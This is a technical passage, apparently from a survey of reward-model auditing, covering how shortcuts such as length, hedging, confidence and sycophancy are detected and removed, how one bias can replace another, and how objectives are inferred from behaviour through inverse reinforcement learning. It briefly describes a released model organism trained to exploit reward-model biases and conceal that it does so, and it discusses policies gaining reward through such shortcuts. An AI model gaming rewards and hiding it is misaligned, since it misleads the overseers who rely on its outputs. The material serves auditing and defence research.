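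How often the feature occurred in the sampled answers mattered more. Detection was best when many answers had the feature and many did not, and worse when nearly all or nearly none did. If a feature occurs in one answer in 1,000, a sample of 100 answers has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Varying the proposals in later rounds can sometimes find such features, as it did with triple spaces, but the recall test covered only the first proposals. Each setting also had only ten trials, so even ten successes would be compatible with a true recall of about 72%.

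A better test would plant unfamiliar features as well as well-known ones, vary how often they occur, and run the whole search without telling the auditors what to expect. Something similar exists for policies. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a language model trained to exploit biases in reward models and conceal that it does so. The model is meant as a testbed for auditing methods, and it replicates one that four teams of people investigated in an earlier exercise.

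Recall on planted biases still applies only to similar biases. Wang and colleagues planted biases that changed the score by the same amount in every answer. But the natural preference for triple spaces reversed between conversation and email, and a search that reliably finds constant effects could easily miss a bias like that.

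## Removing a shortcut and testing again

After finding a shortcut, an auditor can test the reward model further by trying to remove it. If deleting one direction from the model's activations removes the bias and leaves accuracy unchanged, this is causal evidence that the bias depended on information encoded along that direction, and that most of the model's other judgements did not. If the bias remains, the model must also encode it elsewhere. If the bias disappears but accuracy falls, the direction also carried information that the model needs.

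### Deleting a direction

Fein and colleagues find the direction with a difference-of-means probe. They collect the last layer's activations for $n_+$ answers that have the feature and $n_-$ answers that lack it, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1:

$$p = \frac{\bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^-}{\lVert \bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^- \rVert}, \qquad \bar{h}^{+} = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i h_i^{+}, \qquad \bar{h}^{-} = \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_j h_j^{-}.$$

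They then subtract from each activation $h$ the part that lies along $p$. This step is a null-space projection:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

A strength $\alpha$ of 1 removes a feature completely. When several features are removed together, their directions are first made orthogonal, because any overlap would otherwise be subtracted twice.

In the two-feature example, an activation is a pair of numbers, correctness and length, and the reward weights are 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose short correct answers have the activation (1, 0) and long correct answers (1, 3). The difference is (0, 3), so $p$ = (0, 1), and the projection sets the length of every answer to 0. A short correct answer still scores 0.2, but the score of a long wrong answer falls from 1.8 to 0. The correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's rises from −1.6 to 0.2, and the probability of preferring the correct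 answer rises from 0.17 to 0.55.

The result depends on which answers the auditor uses to build the probe. If the auditor compares wordy correct answers with concise wrong ones, the difference is (1, 3), and $p$ is about (0.32, 0.95). The reward weights point in exactly this direction, so the projection removes the whole reward and every answer scores 0. The auditor would then find no length bias, even though the reward model no longer works. Fein and colleagues avoid this by building the length probe only from correct solutions to the same mathematics problems.

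When the reward is a weighted sum of the final activations, deleting a direction is equivalent to changing the weights:

$$w^\top\big(h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p\big) = \big(w - \alpha\,(w^\top p)\,p\big)^\top h.$$

A successful removal at this layer therefore shows which information the final score uses, but not where in the network the bias arises.

### Results for length and hedging

The table shows results for the five reward models, in per cent, before and after the length direction was removed. The first two columns give the share of mathematics problems on which each model scored a correct solution above a wrong one.

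| Reward model | Wordy correct solution | Concise correct solution | RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 83.7 → 46.6 | 49.5 → 45.8 | 26.4 → 24.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5 → 75.9 | 79.3 → 78.9 | 69.8 → 69.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2 → 75.5 | 81.2 → 81.9 | 79.8 → 77.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0 → 81.4 | 84.9 → 84.5 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7 → 69.8 | 75.2 → 75.3 | 89.4 → 89.5 |

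In three of the newer models, removing the shortcut restored much of the accuracy lost to wordiness and barely changed the results for concise solutions. The change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. The DeBERTa-based model's accuracy dropped to about chance, which confirms that it had been choosing wordy solutions for their length and using little other information.

Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe this as non-inferior, meaning that a statistical test ruled out a loss of more than 5 percentage points. That margin is about the gap between first and fifth place on the public ranking, so a model could pass the test with a loss that many developers would find unacceptable.

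The correlation between reward and length is harder to interpret. On RewardBench 2, it fell from 0.611 to 0.067 in the DeBERTa-based model, the clearest sign that a probe built from school mathematics works on other text. But that model's accuracy was already close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the removal could do little damage to it. In the four newer models the correlation rose, and the rise was significant in AllenAI's (from 0.369 to 0.441). These models had penalised wordy correct solutions, and removing the penalty gave longer answers more reward. An auditor who judged the repair only by whether this correlation fell would have rejected it for the models it helped most.

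Removing the hedging shortcut cut the average loss of accuracy from 22.6 percentage points to about zero. Skywork-Llama-8B now chose a hedged correct answer over a direct wrong one on 68.1% of the mathematics questions, up from 26.5%. Its preference for direct wording also began to depend on whether it could answer the question. Before the removal, it always preferred the direct form of the correct answer. Afterward, it did so 59.9% of the time when it ranked the answers correctly and 50.8% of the time when it did not.

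Removing a direction completely sometimes made the reward model worse. Fein and colleagues also removed the directions for stated confidence, then tested again whether the confidence level a reward model favours correlates with correctness. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, though removal at half strength left it unchanged. The confidence direction apparently held mostly bias in Skywork-Qwen-8B but a good deal of useful information in Skywork-Llama-8B.

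### Biases that resist removal

Removing agreement with the user gave much worse results. Fein and colleagues built the probe from answers that agreed or disagreed with a user's suggestion. They then measured how often a wrong suggestion led the reward model to err on questions it otherwise got right, and how often a right suggestion led it to the correct answer on questions it otherwise got wrong.

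Removing the shortcut from AllenAI's model cut its acceptance of correct suggestions on MMLU from 82.6% to 37.2%, and its agreement with incorrect ones from 50.0% to 36.2%. On the mathematics questions, acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, while agreement with incorrect ones rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. An auditor who looked only at incorrect suggestions on MMLU would have concluded that the repair had worked.

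A second experiment suggests why. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell two kinds of activation apart, removed the direction it used, and trained another classifier on what remained. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two kinds perfectly. For length in AllenAI's model, the score fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so a single direction held nearly all the information about length. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, which suggests that the smaller model encodes length along several directions.

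When the classifier had to separate agreement with right users from agreement with wrong ones, it first scored only 0.49 to 0.77. The reward models seem to represent both mostly as agreement, so Fein and colleagues had no clean direction for undeserved agreement to delete. They also class sensitivity to the style of particular language models as resistant, but the evidence for this is weaker, because one removal lowered the style scores from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, much as it did for some of the biases they class as simple.

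### When one bias replaces another

A repair can also remove the bias it targets and strengthen a different one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study this outcome in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Lamparth and Fein also led the probe experiments, so the paper is partly a warning about their own kind of method.

Reward bias substitution happens because shortcuts tend to occur together. A reward model that favours long answers may also favour confident ones. If developers stop rewarding length, the policy can still earn reward by sounding confident. Cutting hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer, and it also makes the answer sound more confident.

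Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer and repeated each setting four times. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
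| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, did not change, so auditors who checked only length and MMLU would have approved the penalty. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both the rise in confidence and the loss of accuracy. It is less clear that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, because confidence rose by only 0.04 and the shorter answers may have left out useful reasoning.

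Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, although a length penalty could favour endorsement as well as confidence. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people describing a personal conflict. They found that responses endorsing the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt.

#### Why the audit data cannot show it

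Many corrections estimate how much the reward depends on a feature and subtract that amount. If $\phi_i$ measures the feature, the corrected reward is

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $g_i$ is the feature's coefficient in a regression of the reward on all the measured features, using the audit data. Repeating the regression on the same data gives a coefficient of exactly zero, whatever the correction does elsewhere. A policy trained on $R'$ writes different answers, in which the features may be related differently.

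Lamparth and colleagues prove that this can hide the difference between a good repair and a harmful one. In their example, an answer has three features: length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length. In the audit data the features are uncorrelated. In the answers of the policy that the developers are about to train, length may be correlated with the other two. Write $\rho_j$ for its correlation with feature $j$, and give every feature a variance of 1. If the answers follow a normal distribution, the correction changes the trained policy's average for feature $j$ by

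$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\rho_j}{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The policy no longer gains by writing longer answers, so whatever went with length in its answers changes too. The next table shows four starting policies with $\beta = 1$, using a version of the paper's numbers.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
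| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit data are the same in all four rows, so any score an auditor computes from the audit data is also the same, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in it. An auditor can tell the four outcomes apart by measuring quality and the other features in the trained policies' own answers. Adding a sycophancy test to the benchmark wouldn't help, because its questions would still use fixed answers.

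The proof requires the audit answers to differ from those of the starting policy. If the auditor samples the audit answers from that policy and knows $\beta$, they can predict the outcome by giving more weight to the answers that training would favour. The prediction becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

#### A published correction under best-of-N

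Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a length calibration that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. It fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the rewards. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the calibration cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across the five reward models.

That correlation pools answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose a simple question has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 0, and a harder question has answers of 300 and 400 words that both score 2.5. Within each question, length makes no difference to the score. But a straight line fitted to all four scores rises by 1 point per 100 words. Subtracting that line gives scores of 0.25 and −0.75 for the first question and 0.75 and −0.25 for the second.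 The pooled correlation is now zero, but the shorter answer to each question scores 1 point higher than the longer one.

The real models behaved similarly. Each reward model scored 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, and the table shows the correlation between reward and answer length within each prompt, averaged over prompts.

| Reward model | Original | After calibration | After removing the length direction |
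| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 |

After calibration, all three Skywork models favoured shorter answers instead of longer ones. In three of the four newer models, the correlation with length ended up further from zero than before. On the mathematics problems, the correlation shifted towards longer answers and grew in all four models. The accuracy of the solutions selected with AllenAI's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

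Removing the length direction worked better by this measure, but it did not always improve the selected answers. Fein and colleagues had a judge compare the answers chosen by the repaired and original reward models, adjusting for length. The repaired version won more than half of the comparisons for four reward models but only 46.2% for AllenAI's. AllenAI's model had gained the most in the test with wordy solutions, and its correlation with length on AlpacaEval was now almost zero. Fein and colleagues used a new probe for these prompts, so the two results are not for exactly the same repair. They still show that eliminating a length correlation can make a reward model choose worse answers.

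An audit that reports one bias on one dataset cannot establish that a repair worked. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias and found that none gave enough evidence that its repair worked. For five of them, quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve reported that the trained policy improved but did not track other biases in its answers. The remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's quality.

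### What other repairs reveal

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the reward head, the final layer of weights that turns the activations into a score. They train a sparse autoencoder in which chosen features must track named attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For each attribute $a$, they compute $C_a$, the direction in which the activations vary with that feature, and change the weights to

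$$w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a + \epsilon}\,C_a.$$

This is the same null-space projection, with $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$ and a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. Liu and colleagues choose the direction and the strength differently. For each attribute, they use the strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a fixed amount.

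The method then chooses edits for a new dataset by ranking the attributes on how strongly the reward varies with them in that dataset and how much each edit would change the scores. This requires no preference labels. An auditor can use the ranking to see quickly which attributes matter for a particular kind of prompt. The ranking can't show that an attribute is a spurious shortcut, since the reward may vary with confidence, for example, only because the confident answers are better.

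Combining several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models by 8.3 percentage points on the hard condition of *RM-Bench* and by 18.0 points on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of human preferences that conflict with style. On Arena-StyleConflict, RM-Mistral-7B rose from 20.3% to 56.1%. Its original score was far below chance, which is a strong sign of a shortcut. A 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model improved only from 36.2% to 43.6%, so it probably still relies partly on a shortcut.

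These two tests cannot detect overcorrection, so an auditor needs to add pairs in which the better answer has the more elaborate style. Liu and colleagues also used the edited RM-Mistral-7B for best-of-N selection and for training. A separate language model judged the resulting answers less padded, less sycophantic and similar in quality.

CIRM intervenes on bias-related neurons while the reward model is scoring an answer. This can help locate a bias, because neurons lie throughout the network, whereas an edit to the reward head affects only the last step. If changing a few neurons removes the bias, those neurons are part of its cause. But a neuron can serve several purposes, so the auditor has to check the model's other judgements just as carefully.

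*Patterning in Practice* works on the training data instead. It uses estimates called susceptibilities to identify which training pairs support a shortcut and which oppose it. If retraining with new weights on those pairs removes the bias, the auditor has evidence about where the bias came from as well as how the model represents it. Reweighting can work only if some pairs in the data oppose the shortcut. In the two-feature example none do, so no choice of positive weights could favour correctness over length. If reweighting fails, the developers may therefore need new data.

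### A retest procedure

A retest should compare the original and repaired reward models on the same material. The steps below combine recommendations from Lamparth and colleagues with checks based on the other experiments.

1. Before the repair, list the biases to track and the size of change that would count as a failure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy. An automated search can add features that are specific to the reward model.
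2. Test the repaired bias on new counterfactual pairs, with prompts and a rewriter that played no part in the repair. Include cases where the feature accompanies the better answer and cases where it accompanies the worse one, so that a reversed bias is visible. Compare answers within each prompt, as well as across prompts.
3. Check accuracy separately for each reward model and type of question, along with the spread of the scores. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction cut the average gap between good and bad answers from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy moved by only 0.1 percentage points. If all the rewards shrink by a factor of four, a policy trained with the same $\beta$ behaves as if $\beta$ were four times larger.
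4. Repeat the tests for every other bias on the list, including those that the original reward model passed. For agreement with the user, measure right and wrong suggestions separately.
5. Let both reward models select answers by best-of-N, or train a policy briefly with each. Use at least two starting policies from different model families, because the same repair can help one and harm another. Measure the average of every listed feature in the resulting answers, and measure quality with an answer key or a judge that does not share the reward model's criteria.
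6. If quality falls, repeat the previous step with weaker versions of the repair. If a partial removal gives better answers than the original reward model does, the full repair was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information, and the developers need a more selective repair.
7. Report the results for every listed feature with their margins of error. A long list will produce some false alarms, so confirm any surprising change on new prompts. If nothing else moved, the supported conclusion is that the repair caused no detectable substitution among the features on the list.

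## Inferring an objective from behaviour when many objectives fit

The audits described so far need a reward model that the auditor can run. An auditor who has only a trained policy can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from its behaviour, but many reward functions usually explain the same behaviour. Some differ only in ways that never matter, while others match on everything the auditor has observed but score a new answer differently.

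### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell start from optimal behaviour and derive the set of all reward functions that would make it optimal. This set always has more than one member. For example, it always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), give an example with more plausible candidates. An expert keeps returning to one state. From there, its usual action leaves it in place 40% of the time and sends it to each of two other states 30% of the time. The expert may value the state it returns to, or it may value either of the other two and return only to reach them. This is non-identifiability, where several reward functions explain the same data equally well.

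Ramachandran and Amir therefore compute a posterior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions after the data have been taken into account. They begin with a prior distribution and treat each of the expert's actions as evidence, using

$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, Q^*(s,a,R)\big).$$

Here $Q^*$ is the total future reward the expert expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ is how reliably the expert picks good actions. The expert can therefore make mistakes, and the auditor does not need to see its whole policy. Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case that returns the single most probable reward function when the expert behaves optimally and the prior favours rewards near zero in a particular way. Ramachandran and Amir warn that the posterior often has several peaks, so the highest one may represent the rest poorly.

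They also prove that a developer who has to choose one policy should choose the one that is optimal for the average reward function under the posterior. But the average does not show how uncertain that choice is.

Ramachandran and Amir could check their posterior over reward functions directly in a simulated problem with 16 states. They collected the reward functions that had produced the same behaviour, and the posterior closely matched them. Nobody can do this for a language model, because it would mean training a new model on every candidate reward.

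### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study how much ambiguity remains when the data are unlimited. They describe a source of data as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into observations. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of data from that source can separate $R_1$ from $R_2$. They describe the intended use as another function, $g$, which might return the best policy for a reward function. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if

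$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions.

Whether an ambiguity is harmful depends on how the reward function is used. For example, adding a constant to every reward for one prompt doesn't change how the answers to that prompt compare, so comparing those answers can't reveal the constant. Best-of-N is unaffected because it also compares answers to a single prompt. But a developer who pools answers to many prompts and keeps the top tenth by reward would keep different answers. The table applies this reasoning to several changes in a reward function.

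| Change to the reward function | Best-of-N | Filtering a pool of answers to many prompts | Training a policy with the same $\beta$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add one constant to every reward | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Add a different constant for each prompt | No effect | Different answers kept | No effect |
| Double every reward | No effect | No effect | Policy moves further from its starting point |
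| Replace the weights (0.2, 0.6) in the two-feature example with (2, 0) | Different answers chosen | Different answers kept | Different policy |

Doubling every reward changes the preference probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model. But an auditor who sees only a trained policy may be unable to detect the doubling, because doubling both the rewards and $\beta$ would have produced the same policy.

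Tasks with many steps allow another harmless change, called potential shaping. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. The agent receives a bonus when it enters a state and pays it back when it leaves, so the best policy stays the same.

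Skalse and colleagues also find that noisy comparisons can contain more information than perfect ones. If the labellers in the two-feature example had chosen the correct answer in every pair instead of 88% of them, the data would show only that the reward gap is positive, not that it is about 2. Noisy comparisons have this advantage only if the labellers' mistakes follow the assumed pattern, with more errors on near ties.

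Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can cause harm in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the reward depends on which state follows an action, a learned reward can be almost unconstrained wherever actions have different results in the new environment than in the old one. They add that if the agent reaches very different states in the two environments, the learned reward in the new one depends mostly on the tendencies of the learning algorithm, as it did in the two-feature example.

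### A posterior for the two-feature example

A posterior makes this gap in the evidence measurable. Suppose the auditor begins with a standard Gaussian prior, under which each weight has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and the two are independent. Every one of the 100 pairs has the feature difference (1, 3), so the data carry information only about the sum

$$g = w_{\text{correct}} + 3\,w_{\text{length}}.$$

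Adding any multiple of (3, −1) to the weights leaves $g$ unchanged. In that direction, the posterior is exactly as wide as the prior.

A Gaussian centred on the most probable weights, with its width set by the curvature there, approximates the posterior well. Its centre is very close to (0.2, 0.6), the weights that gradient descent found. The precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix, is

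$$\Lambda = I + n\,p(1-p)\,x x^\top, \qquad x = (1,3),\quad n = 100,\quad p \approx 0.88.$$

For a pair with feature difference $d$, the variance of the reward gap is $d^\top \Lambda^{-1} d$. On a familiar pair, where $d$ = (1, 3), the estimated gap is 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. On a pair where the correct answer is the shorter one, $d$ = (1, −3), the estimated gap is −1.6, with a standard deviation of about 1.9.

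The estimate of −1.6 is therefore less than one standard deviation from zero. The posterior gives a probability of about 20% that the correct answer has the higher reward, so even the sign of the gap is uncertain. The best-fitting weights alone do not show this uncertainty. Averaging over the posterior raises the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the correct answer from 0.17 to 0.27.

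Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the prior. The variance on the conflicting pair is about 3.66, and 3.6 of that comes from the direction the data do not constrain. With 10,000 pairs of the same kind, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.03 on familiar pairs but remain 1.9 on conflicting pairs.

A few pairs of the right kind are far more informative. Suppose the auditor adds ten pairs in which the correct answer is the shorter one, and labellers choose the correct answer in nine of them. The estimated gap on such pairs changes from −1.6 to about +1.5, and its standard deviation falls to about 0.75.

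### One estimate from a language model

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models before the Alignment Auditor did, but each fit produced a single reward function rather than a posterior over reward functions. The paper used two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that had been trained with RLHF to be less toxic. The inferred reward is a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. The training loss favours scoring non-toxic outputs well above toxic ones, and it penalises a pair more heavily when the toxic output scores higher.

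The inferred rewards were tested on 500 sentences, half of them toxic, and classified 84.2% correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. When the original RLHF had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50%, which is chance level.

These accuracies measure how well the inferred reward detects toxicity, not how closely it matches the reward used in training. The inferred rewards were slightly more accurate than the original reward model, so they must disagree with it on some sentences.

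Joselowitz and colleagues saw non-identifiability in their results. They ran the method for 60 passes through the data and kept the reward function from each pass. For the smaller model, they compared eight of these functions that classified toxicity about equally well, with F1 scores above 0.80. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged.) Some of the eight gave toxic sentences large penalties, while others gave non-toxic sentences large rewards.

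Part of this variation is harmless. The smaller model's inferred reward gave toxic sentences a positive average, about 1.1, compared with 11.1 for non-toxic sentences, and Joselowitz and colleagues treat that positive average as a weakness. Subtracting 5 from every reward would make it negative without changing how any two sentences compare. The gap between the two averages relative to the spread of the scores does matter. It is about 2.7 standard deviations for the larger model's reward and 1.9 for the smaller model's, so the larger model's reward separates the two groups better.

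They see the variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the reward function that suits the task or average several. But reward functions from successive passes of one training run lie along a single path, so they probably cover only a small part of the set that fits. Gradient descent in the two-feature example also follows a single path, so sixty steps would give sixty different reward functions, none close to (2, 0).

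### How the Alignment Auditor infers a posterior

Bou and colleagues keep the linear reward but replace the single estimate with a posterior. They pair continuations of about 20 tokens from expert and baseline models, using prompts from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection. The experts include versions of Pythia, SmolLM and Llama. On a fixed set of high-risk prompts, 12–26% of the baseline models' continuations were toxic, and RLHF cut this to 2% or less for most models.

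The features $\phi(o)$ are averages of the language model's internal states over the text $o$, rescaled and then frozen. With a reward of $\theta^\top\phi(o)$, the Bradley–Terry probability that the expert's continuation $o^+$ beats the baseline's continuation $o^-$ is

$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^\top[\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-)]\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale.

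Nobody compared the two texts, but there is a good theoretical reason to use this formula. If RLHF reaches the exact optimum of its objective, the expert's probability for a text is the baseline's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi_E(o \mid p) = \frac{\pi_B(o \mid p)\, e^{R(o)/\beta}}{Z(p)},$$

where $Z(p)$ makes the probabilities for prompt $p$ add up to 1. Suppose someone shuffles the two continuations $a$ and $b$ and asks which one came from the expert. The odds that it was $a$ are

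$$\frac{\pi_E(a \mid p)\,\pi_B(b \mid p)}{\pi_B(a \mid p)\,\pi_E(b \mid p)} = e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta},$$

and these are exactly the Bradley–Terry odds, with $\alpha = 1/\beta$, because the term $Z(p)$ cancels.

Real training only approximates this optimum, and the sampling methods that Bou and colleagues use discard unlikely tokens, so the match is not exact.

The prior on the weights is a Gaussian centred on zero. An exact posterior would be too difficult to compute, so Bou and colleagues use variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Their family consists of Gaussians $q(\theta)$ that give every weight its own mean and variance but treat the weights as independent, known as mean-field Gaussians. The search maximises

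$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(\text{data} \mid \theta)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the pairs, and the second penalises moving away from the prior $p(\theta)$.

The pairs are split equally across five rounds of 3,000 optimisation steps each. The posterior from each round becomes the prior for the next.

#### What independence costs

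In the two-feature example, assuming that the weights are independent hides the greater uncertainty on conflicting pairs. The two weights are tightly linked in the real posterior, because a higher weight on correctness requires a lower one on length. A mean-field Gaussian can't represent this link. Fitted to the same 100 pairs, it gives a standard deviation of about 0.4 on both familiar and conflicting pairs, because (1, 3) and (1, −3) differ only in a sign, which doesn't affect the variance when the weights are independent.

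With this approximation, the estimate of −1.6 appears to be almost four standard deviations below zero, so an auditor would conclude that the reward favours the long wrong answer. The approximation hides the ambiguity that the posterior was supposed to show. With 10,000 familiar pairs, the standard deviation on conflicting pairs would appear to be about 0.04, although it would still be 1.9.

The size of this error in a real language model depends on how the features vary together. Averaged internal states have thousands of correlated components, so the error could well be serious.

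### Toxicity and helpfulness results

Bou and colleagues report detailed results for two Llama models on toxicity and helpfulness. For helpfulness, they took prompts from Anthropic's public preference data and trained the experts with an existing helpfulness reward model. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the inferred reward scores the expert's text higher. AUROC is the probability that the inferred reward ranks a random good text (non-toxic or helpful) above a random bad one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

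| Task | Model | Pairwise accuracy | AUROC for single texts | Log-determinant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.752 | 0.832 | −897 |
| Toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.773 | 0.916 | −1285 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.725 | 0.70 | −778 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.729 | 0.70 | −1184 |

The AUROC figures for toxicity are good evidence that the inferred reward depends largely on toxicity, and the result is better for the larger model. Helpfulness is harder to recover, and using the larger model barely improves the result.

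Pairwise accuracy is harder to interpret. Suppose 26% of the baseline's continuations are toxic, which is the top of the reported range, and none of the expert's are. A reward that scored every toxic text lower and ranked the other pairs at random would be right about 63% of the time. The inferred reward does better, so it presumably uses other differences too. These could be milder degrees of toxicity, which the original classifier also scores, or accidental changes in style. The reported range comes from high-risk prompts, though, and the test pairs may have included more or fewer toxic texts.

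Bou and colleagues' calibration figures are inconsistent with their accuracy figures. Their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, are 0.050–0.056 for pairs. A wrong prediction has a squared error of at least 0.25, so with an accuracy of 0.752, wrong predictions alone should bring the score to at least 0.062. The published scores are below the corresponding minimum in all four experiments, so the two measures can't have been calculated from the same predictions and outcomes. Rescaling the probabilities before scoring may explain the mismatch.

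### Does a shrinking posterior identify the objective?

The last column of the table measures the volume of the posterior. For a mean-field Gaussian, the log-determinant of the covariance is the sum of the logarithms of the variances,

$$\log\det\Sigma = \sum_i \log \sigma_i^2.$$

It fell in each of the five rounds, which Bou and colleagues take as direct evidence that non-identifiability was shrinking. They add that an increase would indicate conflicting data or a misspecified reward. They also compared the five-round procedure with a single round for Llama-3.2-1B on the toxicity task.

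| Measure | Single round | Five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| AUROC for single texts | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Epistemic uncertainty for single texts | 0.127 | 0.068 |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which reward function is right. Accuracy is nearly the same in both columns, so Bou and colleagues conclude that the sequential procedure improves identifiability rather than fit.

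Splitting the data into rounds cannot have this effect by itself. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after five rounds is

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_1,\dots,\mathcal{D}_5) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{k=1}^{5} P(\mathcal{D}_k \mid \theta),$$

and the posterior from one batch of all the pairs is the same product. Exact updating therefore gives the same answer either way.

The approximation changes this only a little. At the optimum of the variational objective, the variance of weight $i$ after round $k$ satisfies

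$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{k,i}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{k-1,i}^2} + \alpha^2 \sum_{\text{pairs in round } k} (\Delta\phi_i)^2\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[P(1-P)\big],$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the difference in feature $i$ between the two texts and $P$ is the predicted probability that the expert's text wins. Each pair adds its own term to the precision, whichever round it is in. The terms can differ somewhat between the two procedures, because $P$ changes as the weights do, but nothing in the formula makes five small rounds much more informative than one large one.

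#### More data or more rounds

The comparison therefore depends on the data in each arm. Bou and colleagues do not state whether the single round used all the pairs or only a fifth of them. A rough calculation suggests it used a fifth. Llama-3.2-1B represents each token with 2,048 numbers, so there should be 2,048 weights. If the prior variance was 1 and the information was spread evenly across the weights, a log-determinant of −196 means the data added about 0.10 to the precision of each weight, while −897 means they added about 0.55. The ratio is about 5.5, close to the 5 expected from five times as much data, but it depends on the assumed prior variance.

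Optimisation may also have contributed. The five rounds took 15,000 steps in total, at 3,000 each. If the single round stopped at 3,000, its variances may still have been shrinking. A fair test would fit all the pairs in one batch until the variances stopped changing, then compare the result with the five-round posterior.

The number of weights also makes the change look larger than it is. A drop of 701 in the log-determinant shrinks the determinant by a factor with more than 300 digits, but the drop is spread over 2,048 weights, so the typical standard deviation is only about 16% smaller.

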